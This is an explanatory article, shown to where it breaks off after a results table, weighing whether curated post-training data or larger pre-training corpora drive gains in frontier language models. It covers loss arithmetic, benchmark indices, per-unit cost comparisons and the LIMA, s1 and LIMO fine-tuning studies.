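# Post-training data versus larger pre-training corpora as the source of gains in frontier AI models

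## The claim and the two stages of training it compares

A frontier language model is one of the most capable text-producing AI systems of its time. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns from far less material, mostly purpose-built: example answers, people's choices between competing answers, and tasks whose results can be graded. Until about 2024, people usually attributed progress in these models to more pre-training, with larger networks trained on more text using more chips. Many people now credit post-training. Their full claim is that carefully built post-training data yields more capability per unit than larger pre-training corpora do, and that it is the main source of gains at the frontier.

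### From a corpus to a base model

Pre-training starts with a corpus of web pages, books, code and other documents. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure the corpus in tokens. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more as a common size. A trillion tokens take up about 3 to 5 terabytes. Labs gather and filter ten to twenty times as much text as they use, so even a very large corpus is a selection, which weakens the contrast between "large" pre-training data and "careful" post-training data.

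The model begins as a network, typically a Transformer, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training changes them. The network processes a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A loss function measures how well those probabilities fit the tokens that did come next, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how to shift each weight to make the real text slightly more likely. Developers can repeat this step over trillions of tokens because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything.

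The score is the pre-training loss, and a short sentence is enough to compute one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Do the same for each of the other tokens to be predicted, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", gave "like" 0.20 after "I really", and gave "chocolate" 0.01 at the end. Then:

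loss = (−ln 0.05 − ln 0.20 − ln 0.01) / 3 = (3.00 + 1.61 + 4.61) / 3 ≈ 3.07

If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the loss falls to about 2.61. For a text of T predicted tokens the general formula is:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Developers compute the loss on held-out text, which the model has not seen in training. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a loss of 3.07 means a perplexity of about 21.5. The model's predictions are then as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens. Greene writes the loss with base-2 logarithms, which makes it the average number of bits needed to store each token using the model's predictions. This is why people who train these systems often call pre-training a form of compression.

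This number describes the base model, which is the model before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) stresses that the number does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

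A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain, which the user had not asked for.

### What post-training adds to the process

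*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as the set of techniques that make base models more useful for particular tasks. It traces the term's first prominent public use to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. Post-training has three main methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the post-training method closest to pre-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a request followed by an answer the developer wants it to reproduce. The answers may come from people or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

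Preference training uses comparisons between outputs instead of example answers. For InstructGPT (2022), people wrote demonstrations for SFT and then compared the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which outputs people preferred, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

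Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests, so it needs no demonstrations or opinions. The model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that succeed. The task, the setting in which the model works and the grader together form an RL environment. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the result, with language models as graders. A model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers is called a reasoning model.

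The order and relative weight of these methods have changed quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, made reinforcement learning central to the training of its R1 model. It first ran reinforcement learning on a base model without SFT, then used the result to seed the reasoning behaviour of the full run. GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, went through SFT and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, acting as an agent and general use, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Other developers in 2026 train many specialist models and merge them into one.

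Mid-training, the late phase of pre-training, fits neither stage neatly. Developers then switch to a smaller and richer mixture of text, often including instructions and worked reasoning. The same worked solution to an algebra problem can therefore count as pre-training data in one lab and as post-training data in another, so anyone dividing the credit between the stages has to decide which one such data belongs to.

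### A score for the finished model

Pre-training loss measures only the base model, not the finished product that people use. The most widely quoted general measure of the finished product is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. A single benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models once they all score near 100%. The ECI gets around this by linking benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them.

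The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, both at once, together with a slope for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (C − D)))

A model whose capability, C, equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Doing well on hard tests raises C more than doing well on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that the estimate doesn't use release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

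An ECI value is abstract, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and is meaningful only when compared with other values or converted back into expected benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's series, OpenAI's o1-mini scores about 137, the full o1 143, and o3, released seven months after o1-mini, 147. For some models, the uncertainty is a few points either way. Because the index measures the finished model, a higher score may reflect a better base model, better post-training, or more inference compute (the compute used each time the model runs), and the score alone does not show which.

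### The claim in five premises

Those who credit post-training data rarely set the argument out in full. It needs roughly the following premises:

1. A small, carefully chosen set of examples can produce large gains in what a model does.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces larger gains still.
3. These gains are ability that pre-training alone would not have shown.
4. Larger pre-training corpora no longer pay as they once did.
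5. Together, these facts explain the record of frontier models.

The claim depends more than it first appears on the premise about what pre-training alone would have shown. If post-training mostly makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally (known as elicitation), much of the credit belongs to the pre-training corpus. The premise about larger corpora is needed because post-training could produce large gains and still come second if another ten trillion tokens of pre-training data would produce larger ones. The last premise is historical, and it is needed because the other four could all hold in careful experiments on small models even if the leading labs got their gains mainly from something else.

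The same slogan is also used for other claims, including that post-training matters more than pre-training and that post-training *data* matters more than post-training *compute*. The latter is a separate claim because in reinforcement learning the developer writes only the task and the grader, while the model generates the text it learns from, which takes compute. At Microsoft's AI division, the median software-engineering rollout takes 93 minutes and 249 turns, according to a company chart that Lambert reproduces. Lambert also shows an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, but if the shift is anywhere near that size, a gain from post-training cannot simply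 be attributed to good data.

The remaining claim is that better corpora matter more than larger ones, which is compatible with thinking that pre-training is as important as ever. Patel and Han (2026) take a similar position in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They attribute most of the efficiency gains in public pre-training recipes between 2019 and 2025 to better corpora, and less to better model designs and training methods. They do not argue for post-training.

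### How the claim arose

The main period of scaling up pre-training ran from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023). *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a 2025 essay, estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). For GPT-4, it uses reported figures of 280 billion active weights and 13 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so GPT-4 took 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seventy times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures, but nobody doubts that the increase was very large, and users could easily see the improvement.

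When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people assumed that a much larger GPT-5 would follow within a couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published in December 2024. That same month, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was still plenty of data left. Instead, the labs released a series of smaller models that matched or beat their larger predecessors. By late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information were reporting that big training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the labs themselves. SemiAnalysis disputed this, saying that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected and that Anthropic was using it to generate data and grade answers for a smaller model. Understanding AI suspected that both accounts were true.

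That December Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, gave a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, according to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes the talk as saying, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." Sutskever's reason was that compute keeps growing and data does not, since "we have but one internet", and the talk compared data to a fossil fuel. Sutskever was arguing that new text is running short, not that the return on text is falling, though people have since quoted the line as a broader verdict on pre-training.

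Reasoning models were already available as an alternative to scaling up pre-training. OpenAI had released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute by outside estimates, many users found it disappointing compared with the reasoning models. Later that year, a forum post titled *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* took the slowdown in pre-training gains as given and discussed only its implications. Some commenters disputed the premise. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly in comparison with newer models, and was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4.

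### Who holds what

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Mowshowitz thinks pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up the improvement of OpenAI's models in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later. Both writers credit a method of training, but neither says that the curated data was what made it work.

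Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, has long maintained that pre-training never plateaued and only became boring. Raschka says pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets it apply that knowledge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many other techniques mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures alongside the argument, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find a marked speed-up in them since early 2026. Pachocki acknowledges that loss leaves out advances made outside pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis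 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this as one of four difficulties they draw from the post.

Neither Raschka's view nor Pachocki's implies that gains must come from larger corpora. Loss can also fall because the corpus's contents, the network or the training method improved, and Raschka names the share of code in the training mixture as one likely source of further gains. His post is compatible with the view that enlarging the corpus alone no longer helps.

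The 2025 essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* accepts that post-training was then the cheaper way to improve a model, but predicts a return to pre-training because of cost. It argues that reinforcement learning would have to cover a great many domains one after another and that long reasoning is expensive to run for every customer, whereas a bigger and better base model helps in all domains and needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

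Lambert is deliberately hard to place on either side. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, says that post-training, still fairly light a year and a half earlier, has become the "core lever" of progress at the frontier, which sounds like the claim itself. But Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes the base model as the platform for post-training and calls it reductionist to conclude that pre-training is unimportant. The two statements are compatible because post-training can be the source of the latest gains and still depend on the base model. If stronger base models gain more from the same reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed share of the credit to assign to either stage.

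Others think a share can at least be estimated. In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov attributes roughly half of the recent improvement in open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download) to something other than lower pre-training loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed frontier models.

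## What "more capability per unit" can mean

Whether post-training data yields more capability per unit depends on the unit, which can be examples or tokens, FLOP, dollars, or bits of information. A method can look millions of times better by one of these measures and ordinary or worse by another.

### One fine-tuning set in four units

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their training set had 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning and answers that a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, had written. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. (The more widely quoted 56.7% also needed a trick for lengthening the model's working at inference time.)

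The simplest measure is gain per example or per token. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, so the model gained about 5 points per million tokens. Alibaba had pre-trained the Qwen2.5 series on 18 trillion tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Even if pre-training accounts for the whole starting score of 26.7%, it added about 0.0000015 points per million tokens. The fine-tuning set therefore produced more than three million times as much gain per token.

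The comparison overstates the contribution of the 1,000 examples, because the model could already do a good deal of mathematics before it was fine-tuned on them. A network with random weights would have scored zero after the same fine-tuning. The starting score also did not come from pre-training alone, since Alibaba had already post-trained the model on more than a million examples and with reinforcement learning.

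Post-training's advantage is somewhat smaller when measured per FLOP instead of per token. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, pre-training took 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on their examples five times, for a total of 23.5 million tokens and about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The advantage per FLOP is therefore around 670,000 times, a fifth of the advantage per token.

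The fine-tuning took about seven hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a way to convert FLOP into a rough price, assuming that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. On those assumptions, pre-training the Qwen model cost between $4 million and $19 million.

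The last unit is the bit, which measures how much a training signal could teach the model. A token to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a token that the model fully expected carries none. At 3 bits per token, a common rough figure for a model well into its training, the two stages compare like this:

| Unit | Pre-training | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
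| Tokens of text | 18 trillion | 4.7 million | 3.8 million |
| FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 770,000 |
| Cost of chip time | $4–19 million | a few tens of dollars | hundreds of thousands |
| Bits, at 3 per token | 54 trillion | 14 million | 3.8 million |

Counting bits gives no more information than counting tokens when comparing SFT with pre-training, because both provide a signal at every token. The count in bits looks very different for reinforcement learning, which doesn't provide a signal at every token.

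### When people write the data

The s1 training set was cheap because a model wrote the answers. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume that each human-labeled example costs about $100. At that price, the 1,000 examples would have cost $100,000, thousands of times as much as the chip time.

Zhu and Kang estimate that the industry's data-labelling costs in 2024 were about 3.1 times its compute costs for training. They compare the combined estimated revenues of the main data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the combined reported compute costs of training that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They also find that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, but they attribute the 88-fold increase largely to Mercor's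 growth and don't expect that rate to continue.

Zhu and Kang add two cases with published training details. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, spent about $500,000 on compute for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which used about 140,000 samples. If people had written the labels at $100 each, they would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much, but MiniMax did not publish what it paid. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotated examples, which Zhu and Kang price at $60,000, or 167 times as much. They note that data would still be the larger cost even if their prices were ten times too high.

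A bigger problem with the industry ratio is that it compares the labelling companies' total revenue, from all customers and for all purposes, with the cost of the final training runs of a handful of models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If the other labs were similar, counting all of that spending would lower the ratio from 3.1 to about 0.3.

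Even at the higher ratio, the figures don't clearly support either side. Labs would be unlikely to pay so much for data that did little. But the more an example costs, the less capability each dollar spent on it buys. Post-training data written by experts could yield millions of times more capability per token than pre-training data, yet no more per dollar.

### Information per token and per episode

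In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to learn from. In pre-training, a language model may have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so finding out which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is has only about 11 bits left to learn. Once pre-training is well under way, the preceding text makes the next token predictable enough to leave about 3 bits, but the model still gets this information at every token.

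In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the grader marks only the finished rollout, which Ord calls an episode. If the model succeeds with probability p, the mark provides on average:

bits per episode = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward gives the model at most 1 bit of information per episode when it succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum length for an episode in the first reasoning models. At that length, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For agent tasks with a million tokens per episode, it gets millions of times less.

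Ord is careful about what follows. The figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and a grader that gives partial marks can provide more than one bit. Some bits are also worth far more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful to know, while a great deal of internet text is of no use to anyone. This last caution bears directly on the claim, because:

capability per FLOP = (bits per FLOP) × (capability per bit)

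Ord's calculation concerns only the first factor. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, addresses the second. It argues that most of the bits in pre-training concern details of wording that are irrelevant to the task, whereas the one bit at the end of an episode is entirely about the task. As evidence, it cites fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. This gives the model a signal at every token, so it should easily beat reinforcement learning if only the number of bits mattered, but in practice it does worse.

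In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Some of the 15-point gain may reflect prompts and answer formats, since the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training under a different set-up in the paper. In that second set-up, training 13 numbers still raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%.

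Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information a model stores during SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen model on three-digit addition with each method, and both versions reached about 94% to 96% accuracy. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning about 57. They then planted secrets in the training data for another task, such as a two-digit code belonging to a fictitious user. SFT stored 92% of the information in these codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly, so it was hardly ever rewarded for one.

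These experiments used synthetic tasks and a model with half a billion parameters, but they suggest when the reply to Ord holds. A scarce bit can add a lot of capability if the model already produces the right behaviour some of the time, but almost none if the model would have to guess an arbitrary fact.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning without SFT. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, counts 5.3 million episodes in that training, and so at most about 5.3 million bits of information, which would fit in 700 kilobytes. In an essay written with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reports that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of this training. That is far more capability per bit than pre-training provides. The advantage per FLOP is much smaller, because the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much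 compute as pre-training the base model, whereas the s1 fine-tuning took less than a 700,000th.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test and a gain of ten points on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to express both as the extra pre-training compute that would have had the same effect. Their method has four steps:

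1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The estimates of compute-equivalent gain use data from other papers, so they are often only lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks is more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as pre-training.

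Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training. These results support the claim about post-training data less strongly than they seem to, because the survey covered a wider category of techniques. It includes prompting a model to work step by step, which gained more than 9 on many benchmarks and needs no training. The cost figures also exclude human labour, which may be the largest cost.

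The gain from the same training also varies widely with the benchmark. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues report a gain above 3,900 for following instructions, above 130 for some other language tasks, and none for many more.

A high compute-equivalent gain may mean that the post-training was very good, or that more pre-training would have done little for that particular test. Suppose that ten times the pre-training compute adds 5 points on some test. A fine-tuning set that also adds 5 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If ten times the compute would have added 20 points, the same fine-tuning set would have a gain of only about 1.8.

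In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that, for reasoning models, new training techniques let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a lab had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the lab could match that performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

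Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate that is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark. In the illustration, post-training costs $2 million both before and after the change in technique, so the example is not a case for spending more on post-training. Better data may have been part of the new technique, but the estimate does not separate its effect from the effects of better algorithms or of reasoning models working longer at inference time.

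### What the final run leaves out

All these figures cover a single successful training run. Before that run, a lab experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which less than a tenth went to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). All three estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending, not FLOP. But most of the money clearly goes to work other than final runs, and nobody outside the labs knows how much of it goes to post-training. Epoch AI likewise cautions about its own illustration that a cheaper final run does not mean the model cost less to develop, because post-training at a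 new scale requires many experiments.

The seven chip-hours also exclude the computation that went into the teacher model and its answers. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer 59,029 questions, then kept 4.7 million tokens of the results as the s1 training set. At an average of about 3,600 tokens of working per question, Gemini generated more than 200 million tokens, and Google had already paid to train it. Commercial labs can benefit in the same way. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Some of what looks like efficient post-training is therefore capability transferred from a model that someone else paid to train.

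Compute totals can also leave out work that supports pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of that model's pre-training compute budget. Labs also train reward models and use language models to filter and rewrite data. Epoch AI usually adds only the pre-training and post-training runs, which leaves this work out.

### Average and marginal return

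Dividing a total gain by a total input gives the average return. A lab deciding what to do next needs the marginal return, the gain from one more unit, which can be very different. Muennighoff and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on all 59,000 examples. It solved 16 of the 30 AIME problems, against 15 for the model trained on the best 1,000, and training took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. The first 1,000 examples added seven solved problems and the other 58,000 added one, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of this size.

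Epoch AI's joint essay compares two frontier models, GPT-4o and o1. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI judges that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing as additional pre-training. This is the right kind of comparison for the claim because it covers the gain from additional compute at each stage. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the training, since the version of o1 tested also used far more compute per answer, and it's only a best guess that o1 started from GPT-4o.

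A marginal return also changes as spending grows. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million and tripling pre-training an extra $400 million, so post-training is the easy choice. If the two budgets were equal, the same rule would give neither an advantage. SemiAnalysis projects that at the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will use about eight times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. If tripling either one were still equally useful then, an extra unit of compute would be about eight times as useful in pre-training. Nobody has shown that the rule holds at those spending levels. But the claim that post-training yields more capability per unit could have been true at the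 margin in 2024 and false two years later, even if neither method had become more or less effective.

### Why there is no single share of the credit

Suppose a lab improves both its base model and its post-training, and that someone tests all four combinations. The scores below are invented.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40 | 55 |
| New base model | 45 | 75 |

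Together, the two changes raise the score from 40 to 75, a gain of 35 points. If the lab changes the post-training first, that adds 15 points and the new base model then adds 20. If the lab changes the base model first, that adds 5 points and the new post-training then adds 30. Post-training therefore accounts for 43% of the gain in one order and 86% in the other, and no further testing can settle which share is correct.

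The difference arises because the new post-training works better on the new base model. If each change added the same number of points regardless of the other, the order would not matter. Real training stages probably interact in this way. For instance, Davidson and colleagues note that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more, but they do not try to measure such effects.

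Outsiders rarely have all four scores. A lab typically releases the old model (40) and the new one (75), and keeps the two mixed combinations internal if it trained them at all. With all four scores, one could average each component's gain over the two upgrade orders, which gives post-training 22.5 points and the base model 12.5. This average is the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain. The convention is reasonable, but a lab that upgraded its post-training would actually gain either 15 or 30 points, depending on its base model.

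## What a small set of curated examples can teach

The first premise of the claim is that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can produce large gains. Nearly all the evidence for this premise comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### How supervised fine-tuning works

A fine-tuning example is a request together with the answer the developer wants. Training on it takes four steps:

1. Join the request and the answer into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each begins and ends.
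2. Run the model over the sequence. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next token. It always sees the example's own earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else.
3. Compute the loss from the tokens of the answer and ignore those of the request.
4. Use backpropagation to shift the weights so that the answer becomes slightly more probable, then go on to the next batch of examples.

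Developers call the third step masking the prompt. Users will write the requests, so the model has no need to learn to write them. If a mask m is 1 for every token of the answer and 0 for every token of the request, the loss is:

loss = −Σ mₜ × ln p(tokenₜ | the tokens before it) / Σ mₜ

Apart from the mask, this is the pre-training loss. For example, the request might be "What is 7 × 8?" and the answer "It is 56", followed by a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives the four tokens of the answer and end marker probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 (invented numbers), the loss is (1.20 + 0.11 + 0.51 + 1.61) / 4 ≈ 0.86. Almost half of it comes from the end marker, so this example would mainly teach the model to stop once it has answered, which a base model often fails to do.

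Muennighoff and colleagues masked the questions in their s1 training set and trained only on the reasoning and answers. Training took 315 updates, with 16 examples per batch and five passes over the 1,000 examples. In a side experiment, they limited training sequences to 4,096 tokens. This cut off the end of 74% of the examples, so the model seldom trained on reasoning that reached an answer. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics test, that model generated about 20,700 tokens of reasoning per problem and scored 30.0%. The model trained on uncut examples generated about 7,000 and scored 50.0%.

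### A thousand good answers

In the best-known early result for small sets, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose Stack Exchange questions from many subjects and kept only highly rated answers. They also dropped answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, because they wanted everything to read like the work of one helpful assistant.

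Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 65% of cases against OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. The comparison did not include LLaMA without fine-tuning, so the study has no score from before the training.

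In further tests on a smaller LLaMA, with ChatGPT as the grader, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise the grade. But adding 30 examples of longer conversations raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

These results measure which response people or a grading model preferred, and a model can win such comparisons without becoming able to solve new problems. Zhou and colleagues likewise took LIMA as a sign that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and only its style of answering afterwards. They also warned that writing examples by hand takes a lot of effort, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

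### Reasoning from 1,000 problems and from 817

Two studies from early 2025 used about as many examples to raise a model's scores on hard problems. Both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics but also science, law and crosswords, and had Google's Gemini write working and an answer for each. Then they filtered:

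| Filter | What it removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 59,029 |
| Quality | Questions on which the call to Gemini failed | 54,116 |
| Quality | Questions with formatting faults, such as missing images | 51,581 |
| Difficulty | Questions that Qwen2.5 could solve at 7 or 32 billion weights | 24,496 |
| Diversity | All but a sample from 50 fields | 1,000 |

For the last step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by field. A program then repeatedly picked a field at random and a question within it, strongly favouring questions on which Gemini had written long working, until it had 1,000. A few hundred questions from sources the team trusted, including past AIME contests, went in directly. The team did not require correct answers, and only 53.6% of them were judged correct in a later check.

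The filter helped mainly on AIME 2024. The model scored 50.0% after training on the 1,000 questions chosen by the full filter and 36.7% after training on a random 1,000, a difference of only four problems. Training on 1,000 questions chosen only for diversity gave 26.7%, the same as before any fine-tuning. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, all the sets of 1,000 gave scores between 90.4% and 93.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, choosing the questions with the longest working did slightly better than the full filter.

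For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They removed those that a small Qwen mathematics model solved within a few attempts, then those that much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, solved too often. They balanced the rest by topic, which left 817. They collected solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, and kept those with clear steps and frequent self-checking.

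| Test | s1 before | s1 after | LIMO before | LIMO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

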